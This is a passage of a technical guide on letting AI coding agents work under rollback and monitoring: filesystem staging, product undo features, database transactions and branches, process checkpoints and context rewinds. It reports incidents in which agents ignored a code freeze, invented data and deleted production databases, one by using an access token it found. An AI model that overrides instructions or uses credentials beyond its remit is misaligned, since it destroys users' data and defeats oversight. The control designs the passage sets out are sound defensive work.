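If the agent lists the directory now, it sees CHANGELOG.md and tea.zip. The real directory still holds the three original files, and YoloFS has copied only the changelog. For review, the command-line program rebuilds the override tree from the journal and compares it with the base. It finds one modified file, one deletion and one rename. The tea task's frame condition allows only the modification, so φ is false and the monitor should abort. YoloFS then empties the tree, the store and the journal.

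If the user wanted all these changes, the commit would replace the old changelog with stored file 1, delete old-prices.csv, and rename photos.zip. If an agent has swapped the names of two files, renaming either one directly would overwrite the other, so YoloFS first gives them temporary names.

YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal, by default after every command. Suppose it takes one after the agent adds the changelog line, and a later command adds the same line again. YoloFS makes a new copy, stored file 2, and leaves file 1 unchanged. To go back, the command-line program replays the journal up to the marker and installs the resulting tree, in which CHANGELOG.md points to file 1 again. Each journal record also contains what the path pointed to before, so the program can work out what one command changed without replaying the whole session. Agents can use snapshots to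 undo their own damage, as they did in 8 of 11 test tasks, but only the user can commit changes.

When YoloFS goes back, it adds another marker to record the jump and keeps the abandoned changes in the store until the session ends in a commit or an abort. The user can therefore still inspect those changes, and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

The design still has gaps. YoloFS copies a large base file in full when the agent opens it for writing, as an overlay does. It makes a new version of a stored file only when a program opens that file. A background process that already has a log open may therefore keep writing into a version that a snapshot was meant to preserve. YoloFS also leaves conflicts between sessions to other tools. It stages changes only from commands that run inside it, so if the shop's database server was already running outside, the new tea prices go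 straight to the real database.

### What shipped products restore

The undo features in current coding agents mostly take snapshots but don't stage changes. In the code editor VS Code, for example, an agent's edits are already on disk while the editor lists them as pending, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. "Keep" only clears the edits from the list, and "Undo" reverses them.

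Many of these features also miss changes made by shell commands. Anthropic states that checkpoints in its coding agent, Claude Code, record only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools. If Claude deletes a file with `rm`, rewinding does not bring it back. Rewinding also usually fails to restore edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. Claude Code skips symbolic and hard links, which let one file appear under several names. Checkpoints in VS Code do not reverse terminal commands either.

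GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI describes rewinding in two incompatible ways. In one passage, a rewind restores only files that Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. In a warning in the same document, a rewind reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits and the results of shell commands, and deletes new files. The warning is probably out of date, because it repeats wording from GitHub's instructions for a Git-based rewind. Until GitHub corrects the warning, it is safer for users to copy their own edits elsewhere before they rewind.

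The table gives the documented behaviour of these and other products in 2026.

| Product | Changes from shell commands | The user's own edits made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Not recorded | Normally not recorded, unless they are in files that the session also edited |
| Microsoft's VS Code | Not reversed | Not specified |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | Contradictory | Contradictory |
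| Nous Research's Hermes Agent | Snapshot before certain commands, such as `rm` and `sed -i` | Kept, unless the user asks for a full restore |
| Docker Agent | Recorded at the end of a turn, except in ignored files and large new ones | Not specified |
| Cline | Recorded after each command | Reverted with the rest of the project |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Reverted if they follow a snapshot | Reverted with the rest of the project |

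A rollback may not restore every file in the snapshot. Hermes keeps a hash of each file it writes with its editing tools. By default, a rollback skips any file that has no hash or no longer matches its hash, because the user may have edited it. It would therefore also skip a file that Hermes itself had damaged with the shell command `sed -i`. Hermes takes a snapshot before running that command, but to undo the damage the user would have to request a full restore, which also overwrites the user's own edits. Hermes decides whether to take a snapshot based on the text of the command, so a Python script that deletes files may not trigger one.

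Some agents don't take snapshots when a user most needs them. Tabnine's command-line agent takes none in "YOLO mode", which runs tools without asking for approval. Hermes and Gemini CLI have snapshots off by default.

Undo can also destroy data. In *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, an early 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply confirms a known bug in which rejecting an agent's changes can delete the whole file. In a *Bug Report* on Google's developer forum, a user says that when they went to restore an earlier turn, the tool offered to delete files that later turns had modified. Two forum posts don't show how common this is, but they are a good reason to check what a restore will do before confirming it.

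### Cordon's rollback trial

Chen and colleagues measured how thoroughly different methods undo an agent's mistakes. They wrote five fixed sequences in which an agent takes a bad step, a method rolls it back, and a check tests whether the task can continue. No language model took part, so every method had to undo the same damage. They ran 15 trials for each method and counted the differences that remained in the files.

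| Method | Median differences left | Resume checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset plus clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

Git restore and reset return tracked files to their recorded contents but leave untracked files alone, so any new files a bad step creates remain. Most of the 73 differences were probably such files, though Chen and colleagues also mention leftover traces of staged effects.

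Running `git clean` fixes most of the failures by deleting untracked files, but it also deletes any untracked notes the user has. The remaining failures came from a sequence in which the bad step changed a file's permissions. Git does not record most permissions, so the reset could not restore them. The median is 0 despite these failures because the other 12 trials passed.

Cordon copies the working directory, runs the command in the copy, and records which files the command created, modified or deleted and which permissions it changed. Because the command hasn't changed the real files, a rollback only has to discard that record and the staged files.

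The trial is small, and Cordon's developers chose the five sequences themselves. They compared Cordon with ordinary Git commands, not with the hidden repositories in shipped products. A hidden repository that records untracked files should do better than 0 of 15, although it would still miss the permissions. To save time, Cordon's snapshots leave out directories such as `.git` and `node_modules` (which holds a JavaScript project's installed packages), so its diff would apparently not show changes that a malicious package made there.

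### Testing a rollback

The following procedure tests a rollback against the failures above. It needs a disposable physical or virtual machine because some steps can destroy data.

1. Build a test project with one file of each awkward kind: tracked, untracked, ignored, larger than 10 MB, inside a nested repository, reachable through a link, and readable only by its owner. Put another file outside the project, in a directory that the agent can write to.
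2. Record the initial state without using the product or Git. On Linux, `find . -printf '%p %y %m %u %l\n' | sort` lists each path with its type, permissions, owner and link target, and `find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2` lists a hash of each file's contents. Run both in the outside directory as well, and save the results where the agent can't change them. GitHub suggests `git status` and `git diff` for checking a rollback, but these commands miss the same ignored files and permissions that a Git snapshot misses.
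3. Start a session, let the product take its snapshot, and have the agent do fixed damage in three ways: with its editing tool, with a shell command such as `sed -i`, and with a Python script. Each should modify, delete and rename a different set of files. The script should also create a file and change a permission.
4. While the session is open, edit one file that the agent has changed and one that it hasn't. Write down beforehand whether each edit should survive the rollback.
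5. If the product claims to stage changes, repeat step 2 on the real files before aborting. Only the manual edits should appear. Anything else means that a change has escaped staging.
6. Roll back, repeat step 2, and compare the lists with the originals. An extra path means that the rollback ignores new files. Matching hashes with different permissions point to the problem that Git had in Cordon's trial. If only the files from the shell command and the script are still wrong, the product tracks only its own editing tool.
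7. Continue the task by building the project, running its tests or giving the agent the next instruction. Chen and colleagues' resume check did this because a rollback has to leave the files in a state from which work can go on.
8. Repeat the test, but kill the harness halfway through a command and restart it before rolling back. Then do it once more after closing the session normally, since Kiro deletes its snapshots at that point.

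A new version can change what a rollback does to the user's own edits, as apparently happened with Copilot CLI, so the whole test is worth rerunning after each update.

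## Snapshotting and branching databases

YoloFS can't stage the tea prices if the database server runs outside it, so the monitor has to use the database's own features. For short tasks on a single database, the agent can work inside one open transaction. For long tasks and changes to the schema (the definitions of tables and columns), it can work on a branch, a writable copy that shares unchanged data with the original. If nobody else writes to the database, the agent can work on the live data, and the monitor can restore the database to an earlier moment if something goes wrong.

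### One open transaction

The examples here use PostgreSQL and a table `products` with the columns `id`, `category`, `name`, `description` and `price`.

1. The monitor copies the table to `monitor.products_before`, which the agent's account can read but not change. This is s.
2. The monitor opens a transaction with `BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ`. Queries in this transaction see the database as it was at the first query, plus the agent's own changes.
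3. The agent works through this connection. The harness refuses any `COMMIT` or `ROLLBACK` from the agent. It also sets a savepoint before each call, because after an error PostgreSQL rejects all further commands until the session returns to a savepoint or gives up the transaction.
4. The monitor tests the rule in the same transaction, then commits or rolls back.

The main query works out from each old row what the new row should be, and returns every product that is different:

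```sql
SELECT COALESCE(o.id, n.id) AS id,
       o.price AS old_price, n.price AS new_price
FROM monitor.products_before AS o
FULL JOIN products AS n ON n.id = o.id
WHERE (n.id, n.category, n.name, n.description, n.price)
      IS DISTINCT FROM
      (o.id, o.category, o.name, o.description,
       CASE WHEN o.category = 'tea'
            THEN round(o.price * 1.05, 2)
            ELSE o.price END);
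```

`FULL JOIN` pairs rows by key and keeps unmatched rows, so deleted and added products show up too. If the query returns nothing, the required price change and the frame condition hold for this table. For the tin that went from 4.00 to 4.41, it returns both prices because the new price should have been 4.20. The query only checks the columns it lists, so changes to a column added later will be missed unless someone adds it to the list.

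A second query covers the size limit and the invariant on prices:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FILTER (WHERE n.price <> o.price) AS changed,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE n.price <= 0) AS not_positive
FROM monitor.products_before AS o
JOIN products AS n ON n.id = o.id;
```

The monitor commits only if `changed` is at most 40 and `not_positive` is 0. The other tables don't need copies if the agent's account can't write to them. `GRANT UPDATE (price) ON products`, with no other write permission, enforces most of the frame condition.

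Changes made in an open transaction are visible only to programs that use the same connection. If the agent updates prices in a transaction and then checks the shop's website, it will see the old prices, because the website uses a separate connection. The agent may then repeat the update.

Locks are a bigger problem, because once the agent has updated the 40 teas, anyone else who edits one of them has to wait until the transaction ends, even if the agent spends five minutes composing the changelog entry. Readers still get the old prices, unless the agent has also run `ALTER TABLE`, which usually locks them out too. PostgreSQL's `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` ends a session that sits idle too long, but this also rolls back the agent's uncommitted changes.

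Schema changes can also defeat the procedure. MySQL and Oracle commit the open transaction before they run a statement such as `CREATE INDEX`, so an agent that raises the prices and then adds an index commits the new prices before the monitor checks anything. A later `ROLLBACK` reports no error but leaves the new prices in place. PostgreSQL keeps most schema changes inside the transaction, so a rollback can still undo both the schema change and the new prices.

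Even in PostgreSQL, a rollback doesn't restore everything. A sequence, the counter that generates new ids, keeps its new value. If the agent inserts three products and the monitor aborts, the next product's id skips three numbers. This rarely matters for products, but it does for invoices in countries that require numbering without gaps.

### Triggers and deferred constraints

The database can do part of the checking itself. A trigger is a function that runs when a row changes, and it can read the row's old and new values as `OLD` and `NEW`. To enforce the tea rule, a trigger needs to compare `NEW.price` with the price in `monitor.products_before`. `OLD` holds the value before the current statement, not the value at the start of the task, so a trigger that requires `NEW.price` to equal 1.05 times `OLD.price` would accept the same increase twice.

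PostgreSQL can also postpone a trigger until the commit:

```sql
CREATE CONSTRAINT TRIGGER tea_rule
AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON products
DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED
FOR EACH ROW WHEN (session_user = 'price_agent')
EXECUTE FUNCTION monitor.check_products();
```

Here `check_products()` runs the main query and raises an error if the query returns a row, which aborts the transaction. This works even if the harness fails to block a `COMMIT` from the agent, as long as the agent's account doesn't own the table and so can't drop the trigger. However, the function runs once for every changed row, so updating 40 prices compares the whole table 40 times.

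The trigger doesn't fire if the agent does nothing, so the monitor still has to check that the required change was made. The trigger also doesn't fire on `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table.

Deferred foreign keys can enforce one of the invariants, that every product belongs to an existing category. An agent can delete a category and recreate it under the same key, as long as every product's category exists at commit. PostgreSQL can't defer a `CHECK` constraint such as `price > 0`, which it tests at every statement.

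### Two sessions that each pass

Suppose the shop must always have at least one caffeine-free tea on sale, and it stocks camomile and rooibos. Two agents each get the task of withdrawing a slow seller.

| Step | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sees both teas on sale | Sees both teas on sale |
| Change | Withdraws camomile | Withdraws rooibos |
| Check | One caffeine-free tea left: pass | One caffeine-free tea left: pass |
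| End | Commits | Commits |

The shop now has none. Database engineers call this write skew. Repeatable read would have stopped the two sessions from changing the same row, but they changed different rows, and each session's check was correct for the state that session read.

The `SERIALIZABLE` isolation level prevents it. PostgreSQL then tracks what each transaction has read and aborts one of the two with a serialization error, and the harness has to rerun that task. Both sessions must use this level, and the monitor must run its check inside the transaction, or the database won't have a record of what the check read. Alternatively, every withdrawal can also update one shared row, so that the two sessions conflict there.

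### Working on a branch

A branch avoids the long locks because the agent never touches the main tables. The agent can also run the shop's own software against the branch and see the new prices there. Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, add branches to the SQL database MatrixOne:

```sql
CREATE SNAPSHOT s0 FOR TABLE products;
DATA BRANCH CREATE TABLE products_agent
  FROM products{snapshot='s0'};
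-- the agent works on products_agent
CREATE SNAPSHOT s1 FOR TABLE products_agent;
DATA BRANCH DIFF products_agent{snapshot='s1'}
  AGAINST products{snapshot='s0'};
DATA BRANCH MERGE products_agent{snapshot='s1'}
  INTO products WHEN CONFLICT FAIL;
```

The diff compares the branch with s0, the state at branching, so it contains only the agent's changes. The merge is harder because people have kept using the main table. Git4Data uses a three-way merge, which compares both the branch and the main table with s0. If only one side has changed a row, the merge keeps that side's version. If both have changed it differently, there is a conflict.

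| Product | At branching | Main table now | Agent's branch | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso beans | 9.00 | 9.50 | 9.00 | 9.50 |
| Assam | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Darjeeling | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.20 | Conflict |
| Oolong (new) | – | 6.00 | – | 6.00 |

Git4Data offers three policies for the conflict over the Darjeeling's price. `FAIL` stops the merge, `SKIP` keeps the main table's 3.80, and `ACCEPT` takes the branch's 4.20. None of them produces the price the shop wants, which is 3.99, 5% above the current one. The oolong's case is worse in a way, because it causes no conflict and its price misses the rise.

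Git4Data also compares whole rows, so there would be a conflict even if a colleague had corrected only the Assam's description, and `ACCEPT` would discard the correction. If the agent and a colleague each add a product and both products get the id 812, the merge treats them as conflicting versions of the same product. Random identifiers avoid this.

The monitor must therefore check φ again even after a clean merge. Gou and colleagues point out that changes to different rows can together violate a constraint that neither branch violates alone, which is another case of write skew. The monitor can create a second branch from the current main table, merge the agent's work into it, and test φ with the current main table as s. The oolong would fail this test. Anyone who approved the earlier diff would also need to review the new one.

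The tea task is simpler without a merge. The agent works out its SQL on the branch, and the monitor runs the finished `UPDATE` on the main database in a short transaction, tests φ and commits if it holds. The statement multiplies the current prices, so the Darjeeling goes to 3.99 and the oolong to 6.30. That makes 41 changes, so the 40-row limit would stop the commit and somebody would have to confirm that the oolong belongs. The locks last only as long as the update and the check. This approach doesn't work when the agent has made hundreds of individual judgments, such as which customer records are duplicates, because there is no single statement to repeat.

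A branch also covers only the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python process that loads a database's schema and keeps using that schema after the database switches to another branch.

### How well databases branch

Database vendors implement branches at different levels. Neon marks a position in the write-ahead log, the record of changes that a database keeps for recovery, and reconstructs a branch's pages from there. Dolt stores data in a tree whose nodes are identified by hashes, much as Git does. Xata copies disk blocks when they change.

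*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested these and other systems with five workloads in which agents create a branch, change it, query it and often throw it away. The smallest workload used ten branches and the largest used a thousand at once. None of the six setups completed all five workloads within the limit of two hours each. On a tree search with 1,000 steps, Neon finished 33 steps because its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches, and Dolt finished 170 because its reads slowed as branches and changes piled up.

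Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, but Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. Ang and colleagues ran Dolt on their own server and Neon as a hosted service, so network delays explain part of Neon's figures. PostgreSQL transactions with savepoints completed the two workloads in which the agent discards each branch as soon as it has evaluated it.

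The tea task needs only one branch, and 20 would be plenty. For a shop that wants to check changes before they go live, merging matters more than the number of branches. The benchmark doesn't test merging because it assumes nobody else is using the database. The paper is also unclear about which products can merge. Its feature table lists Dolt, Xata and TigerData, but the text describes only Dolt as fully supporting merging and comparing.

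Gou and colleagues report much better results for Git4Data. Cloning a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and used about 300 KB, while a full copy took almost two minutes and used 34 GB. Because MatrixOne never overwrites stored data, a comparison only needs to read what either side has written since the branch.

| Changed rows | Git4Data diff | Same diff in plain SQL | Git4Data merge |
|---|---|---|---|
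| 1,000 | 0.19 s | 316 s | 0.35 s |
| 1,000,000 | 3.27 s | 432 s | 16.13 s |

These times are for tables with a primary key. Without one, the diff of a million changes took 60 seconds. The plain SQL version, like the tea price query, reads both tables in full, which is fine for a shop's products but not for a table of this size.

On four of the BranchBench workloads, Git4Data was 8 to 19 times faster than Dolt's MySQL-compatible version. It also finished a 1,000-agent simulation in 400 seconds, while Dolt hadn't finished it after two hours. Six of the seven researchers work for MatrixOrigin, the company behind MatrixOne, and they used their own settings for the workloads, so an independent test would be useful.

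Data lakes, which keep tables as files in cloud storage, can also be branched. Gou and colleagues note that tools such as lakeFS and Apache Iceberg compare files or whole tables, so two branches that change different rows of one table still conflict. The company Bauplan has built a data lake for agents that uses branching. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) presents a prototype in which agents repair broken data pipelines using data branches and correctness checks. The checks are modeled on proof-carrying code, where a host accepts an untrusted program only with a proof that the host can verify. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) adds that a database's method of isolating transactions can't simply be moved to a data lake, where storage and computation are separate and pipelines mix programming languages. Both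 papers show that such a system can be built, but not that it catches most mistakes.

### Live data and point-in-time recovery

If the agent works on live data, the monitor can still run the same queries afterwards, but customers may already have paid the wrong price. The remedy is point-in-time recovery, which loads a full backup and replays the database's log of changes up to a chosen moment.

If the agent starts at 10:00 and the monitor detects the doubled price rise at 10:20, restoring the whole database to 10:00 corrects the prices but also erases every order from those twenty minutes. It is better to restore the 10:00 state as a separate database and copy back only the 40 prices, leaving out any that a colleague has changed since the agent's update.

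Database branches give access to earlier states with little overhead. Neon describes how the app-building platform Replit let users preview an old checkpoint by creating a branch at the checkpoint's exact timestamp. The history typically went back up to seven days, so a mistake noticed on the eighth day could no longer be undone from it. Replit's *Data recovery* also recommends daily full backups, because they don't depend on that window. Replit skips these backups while a database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without access.

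Restoring everything is fine for a development database that only the agent writes to. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* describes this kind of restore, with each checkpoint holding the code, data and schema. For a shop's live database, recovery is better kept as a fallback for the other two procedures. Neon's *AI database versioning* advises taking a snapshot at the start of each agent session, before schema changes, and after successful operations.

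### Deleted production databases

In July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted a production database. The agent had ignored an instruction to freeze the code and had invented data, according to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*, a summary of press coverage. At the time, Replit's apps used one database for both development and live data. DoltHub's *Protecting against Rogue Agents* (2025) used the incident to promote DoltHub's branching database.

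Replit now separates the development and production databases and states that its agent can't modify the production database. But publishing an app applies any changes in the development database's structure to production, including deleted columns and tables. If an agent drops a column during development, publishing the app could therefore destroy production data, so the schema diff is worth reviewing first.

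Having separate databases did not protect PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds while working on a routine task in a staging environment. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. According to Railway, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a single request to delete the storage volume. The token was valid for everything in the customer's account. An open transaction or a trigger would not have prevented the deletion, because the request went directly to Railway and did not pass through the database.

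The backups appeared to be gone too, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said they were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps disaster backups off site. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy it came from. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended the delay to requests like the agent's and to the backups.

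A snapshot protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The tea shop would need three sets of credentials. The agent gets a database login that works only on its branch. The monitor has the key for creating branches and changing the main database, stored on a different machine or under a different user account from the agent. The backups go to a third account, preferably with a different provider, where neither the agent's login nor the monitor's key can delete anything.

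It is easy to leave a snapshot key where the agent can reach it. Neon's instructions for creating a snapshot use an API key from an environment variable, so if the harness passes its environment to the agent's shell, the agent gets the key too. To check whether the agent could delete snapshots, the shop can search the agent's machine for tokens, as the agent at PocketOS in effect did, and try to delete a disposable snapshot with each one.

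## Checkpointing a running sandbox and restoring it

Restoring files and databases does not change the memory of running programs. Suppose the tea shop also keeps a price list in a file, prices.csv, and the agent edits it in a Python session that stays open between tool calls. The session loads the list, raises the price of a tin of Darjeeling by 5%, from 4.00 to 4.20, and saves the file. If the monitor then restores only the file, the price on disk is 4.00 again, but the price in the session's memory is still 4.20. If the agent repeats the 5% rise in that session, it will save a price of 4.41.

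Restoring only the memory also causes errors. If the monitor restores the session's memory to the moment before the session added the line to CHANGELOG.md but doesn't restore the file, the session adds the line again.

A checkpoint needs file state and memory state that are consistent with each other. To return to the state after the agent's i-th action, the monitor must restore the files from that point, Fᵢ, together with the memory of the running processes, Mᵢ. It can use an older copy of the memory if nothing in memory has changed since. For example, if the third action changes only files, M₂ and M₃ are the same, so the monitor can restore F₃ with M₂.

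In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had already solved, caused one failure at a random point in each, and compared several ways of recovering. When they replayed the agent's recorded commands, 6% of tasks succeeded with only the conversation restored, and 48% succeeded with the files restored as well. With a live model, which could try to repair the damage, the figures were 28% and 34%. That difference is only three tasks, so restoring the files may not have helped the live model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes notices that something is missing and makes further changes that take it off course.

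### Ways to restore a process

A virtual-machine snapshot pauses the whole machine and saves its memory, including every process, so nobody has to work out which processes matter. But the disk needs a snapshot from the same moment, and *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, doesn't coordinate its memory snapshots with the disk. If two attempts share a machine, it's also impossible to roll one back without the other.

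CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves a group of processes instead of a whole machine. It writes their memory, open files and other state to an image and later rebuilds the processes from it. CRIU reopens files by their paths, so the right files must be in place before the restore. To save space, it can write only the memory pages the kernel has marked as changed since the last dump. After a restore, every page carries that mark, so the next dump is normally a full one. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) clears the marks before the restored processes resume, which is safe because their memory still matches the checkpoint.

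Forking is faster than either. A Unix process can call `fork` to copy itself, and the two processes share each memory page until one of them writes to it. A checkpointing system can freeze such a copy as a template and fork a new process from it for every restore. The template takes up memory for as long as anyone might want to return to it. `fork` also copies only the thread that calls it, so if another thread was holding a lock, the new process can wait forever for that lock to be released.

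Replay goes back to the initial state and runs the recorded commands again up to the desired point, so it doesn't need a saved copy of memory. This takes longer the further the agent has got, and it works only if every command has the same effect the second time. It also repeats anything the commands did outside the sandbox, such as posting the tea notice.

DAPLab's *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026) describes a common interface to several checkpointing mechanisms, so a developer can run the same agent on each and compare them before choosing one.

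### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for searches in which an agent tries several continuations from the same point and goes back often. It uses forking for speed and keeps a CRIU image as a backup.

For files, DeltaBox extends OverlayFS so that it can switch layers while programs are running. Ordinary OverlayFS fixes its layers when it is mounted, and it can't be unmounted while the agent has files open. DeltaBox also handles a case that YoloFS misses, in which a background process keeps writing to a log that it opened before the snapshot. DeltaBox gives each set of layers a version number and checks it whenever a program uses an open file. If the number is out of date, a write goes to a copy in the current layer, and the checkpointed version stays intact.

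To take a checkpoint, DeltaBox does the following:

1. It waits until the agent's process has finished its action and has only one thread running.
2. The process forks, and DeltaBox freezes the copy as a template. CRIU writes its image in the background.
3. DeltaBox makes the current writable file layer read-only and puts an empty one on top.
4. It adds the checkpoint to its index. If something crashes before this, the unfinished checkpoint never becomes available for a restore.

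To restore, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches to the checkpoint's file layers and forks the template. The switch and the fork can happen at the same time because the new process waits for a command before doing anything. DeltaBox sends this command only after both have finished, so the process never runs with the wrong files. A restore takes about two milliseconds on average.

If other threads or child processes are alive at a checkpoint, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on the CRIU image, which includes them. DeltaBox keeps connections to the language model in a separate process because a forked copy would inherit them in an unusable state.

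Fast restores also help with checking φ. If φ requires a project's tests to pass, running the tests may leave caches and temporary files that appear in the diff. DeltaBox can take a checkpoint before the tests, record the result, and restore the sandbox.

DeltaBox checkpoints the task's repository but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine. Many of the accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected reached outside the project, so DeltaBox as described would not undo them.

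### Crab

Saving every process after every action puts a heavy load on a server shared by many agents. Crab saves only what has changed, which is hard to determine. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in Wu and colleagues' recordings, and most of them contained no sign, such as output redirected to a file, of what they would change. DeltaBox has an option to skip checkpoints after commands listed as read-only. Crab looks at a command's effects rather than its text.

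Crab monitors commands with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It records which files a command creates, deletes, renames or writes. It also checks whether processes have started or stopped and whether the surviving ones have written to their memory. Only the net change counts, so a temporary file that the command creates and then deletes doesn't trigger a checkpoint. Depending on the result, Crab saves the files, the processes, both or neither. More than 75% of turns needed no checkpoint, where a turn is one reply from the model and the actions that follow.

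If only the files have changed, Crab pairs the new file snapshot with the last process image, as with F₃ and M₂ above. Crab takes its checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's next reply. If the reply arrives before the checkpoint is complete, Crab holds it until then.

If the agent program runs inside the sandbox, its memory changes on every turn, so Crab leaves it out of this tracking. A restore can therefore combine an old agent with newer files. Suppose the agent writes "a" to a file in one turn and appends "b" in the next. If Crab restores the agent from before the second turn and the file from after it, the agent appends "b" again and the file contains "abb". To prevent this, Crab logs the agent's exchanges with the model. When the restored agent repeats an old request, Crab answers from the log until the agent has caught up, and the completed actions don't run again.

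Wu and colleagues tested Crab by replaying recorded runs with one crash in each. Crab recovered correctly every time. Restoring the conversation and files without process memory worked in only 28% to 42% of the command-line tasks. They used only tasks the agent could solve without a crash, so the results measure recovery rather than the agent's ability.

If the agent runs outside the sandbox and a crash interrupts a command, Crab restores the sandbox and sends the command again. This is fine for changes to the sandbox's own files. But if the command had already posted the tea notice, the team would receive it twice.

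### The agent's record as part of the state

The third part of the state is the context, which consists of the instructions, earlier replies and tool results that the harness sends to the model. If the monitor undoes the price rise but leaves the context unchanged, the context still lists all 40 updates as successful, and the agent may go on to write the changelog entry for them.

One remedy is to erase everything after the checkpoint from the context. The context then matches the files, but the model may well repeat its mistake because it is working from the same context that led to it. DeltaBox also erases this context when the agent's whole process runs inside the sandbox, because the restored process contains no record of the failed attempt. The search program, which runs outside the sandbox, has to supply any lesson from that attempt.

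The alternative is to keep the context and tell the agent what has been undone. After a rollback, Guo and colleagues' Planarian adds a notice, a description of the restored state, and a record of what happened when the agent previously continued from that point. The agent can then avoid a step that failed, though the context still contains the old tool results and any wrong conclusions the agent drew from them. In a Mario game, an agent that could retry from checkpoints scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't, but that comparison doesn't show whether telling the agent about a rollback works better than erasing the undone steps from its context.

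### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, combine the two. Their system erases the failed steps but adds a note about them. The agent itself decides when to go back:

1. The agent asks for a list of earlier points, chooses one, and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
2. AgentRewind stops the harness and starts a new one, which has to rebuild its own memory by going through the session from the beginning.
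3. Whenever the new harness calls the model, AgentRewind returns the recorded reply without contacting the model's provider. Whenever it calls a tool, AgentRewind returns the recorded result without running the tool.
4. AgentRewind restores the files from a Git snapshot taken at the chosen point.
5. It adds the new note and any earlier ones to the context and makes a real call to the model. From here on, everything runs normally.

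Using the recorded replies keeps the agent's actions consistent with the restored files, since a model asked again might choose different actions. Using the recorded tool results prevents a notice posted before the chosen point from going out again. AgentRewind can't recall a notice posted after that point, and the agent may post another on its second attempt.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has between 5 and 12 hidden requirements, and after a failed submission the agent learns only the first one it has not met. A run ends after five failures in a row on the same requirement. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind solved 87.8% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for agents that continued from their current state and 78.0% for agents that started again with notes on their failures. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind solved 51.2%,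 compared with 33.7% for continuing and 43.1% for starting again, but its advantage over starting again was not statistically significant.

The AgentRewind paper also reports tests using GPT-5.4 in which one part of the system was removed at a time. The first row of the table shows the results for an agent that never returns to an earlier state.

| Files | Context | Note on the failed attempt | Tasks solved |
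|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | No | 62.2% |
| Restored | Failed steps erased | Yes | 87.8% |
| Restored | Failed steps erased | No | 51.2% |
| Restored | Kept | Yes | 65.9% |
| Kept | Failed steps erased | Yes | 43.9% |

Erasing the failed steps from the context without leaving a note did worse than never going back. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to lost information and a greater risk of repeating failed decisions, though they report success rates, not counts of repeated mistakes. The rule that ends a run after five identical failures also penalises repetition heavily. Keeping the full context along with the note did better than erasing without a note, but hardly better than never going back, probably because old results in the context got in the way. The worst variant erased the failed steps from the context but left their changes in the files, so the context no longer matched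 the disk.

One task shows why rolling back only part of a run can help. The agent had to repair a library and then build a catalogue without altering six deliberately damaged test files, but it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. AgentRewind returned the agent to the point just before this mistake, with the library repairs intact and a note about the setting, and the agent met all ten requirements. An agent that continued without rolling back couldn't recreate the original files exactly. Another that restarted from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts.

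MettleBench probably favours AgentRewind, because many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, the gain over carrying on was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind restores only workspace files and the context, not running processes, so the Python session with the wrong tea price could survive a rewind.

### Repeated payments and spent tokens

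Restoring an agent can cause harm that wouldn't have happened if the agent had simply stopped. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent that has to send $500 to a man called Bob:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the payment.
3. The agent asks Bob's own service to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
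4. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the payment.
5. The agent sends the payment again with a new reference number, and Bob has $1,000.

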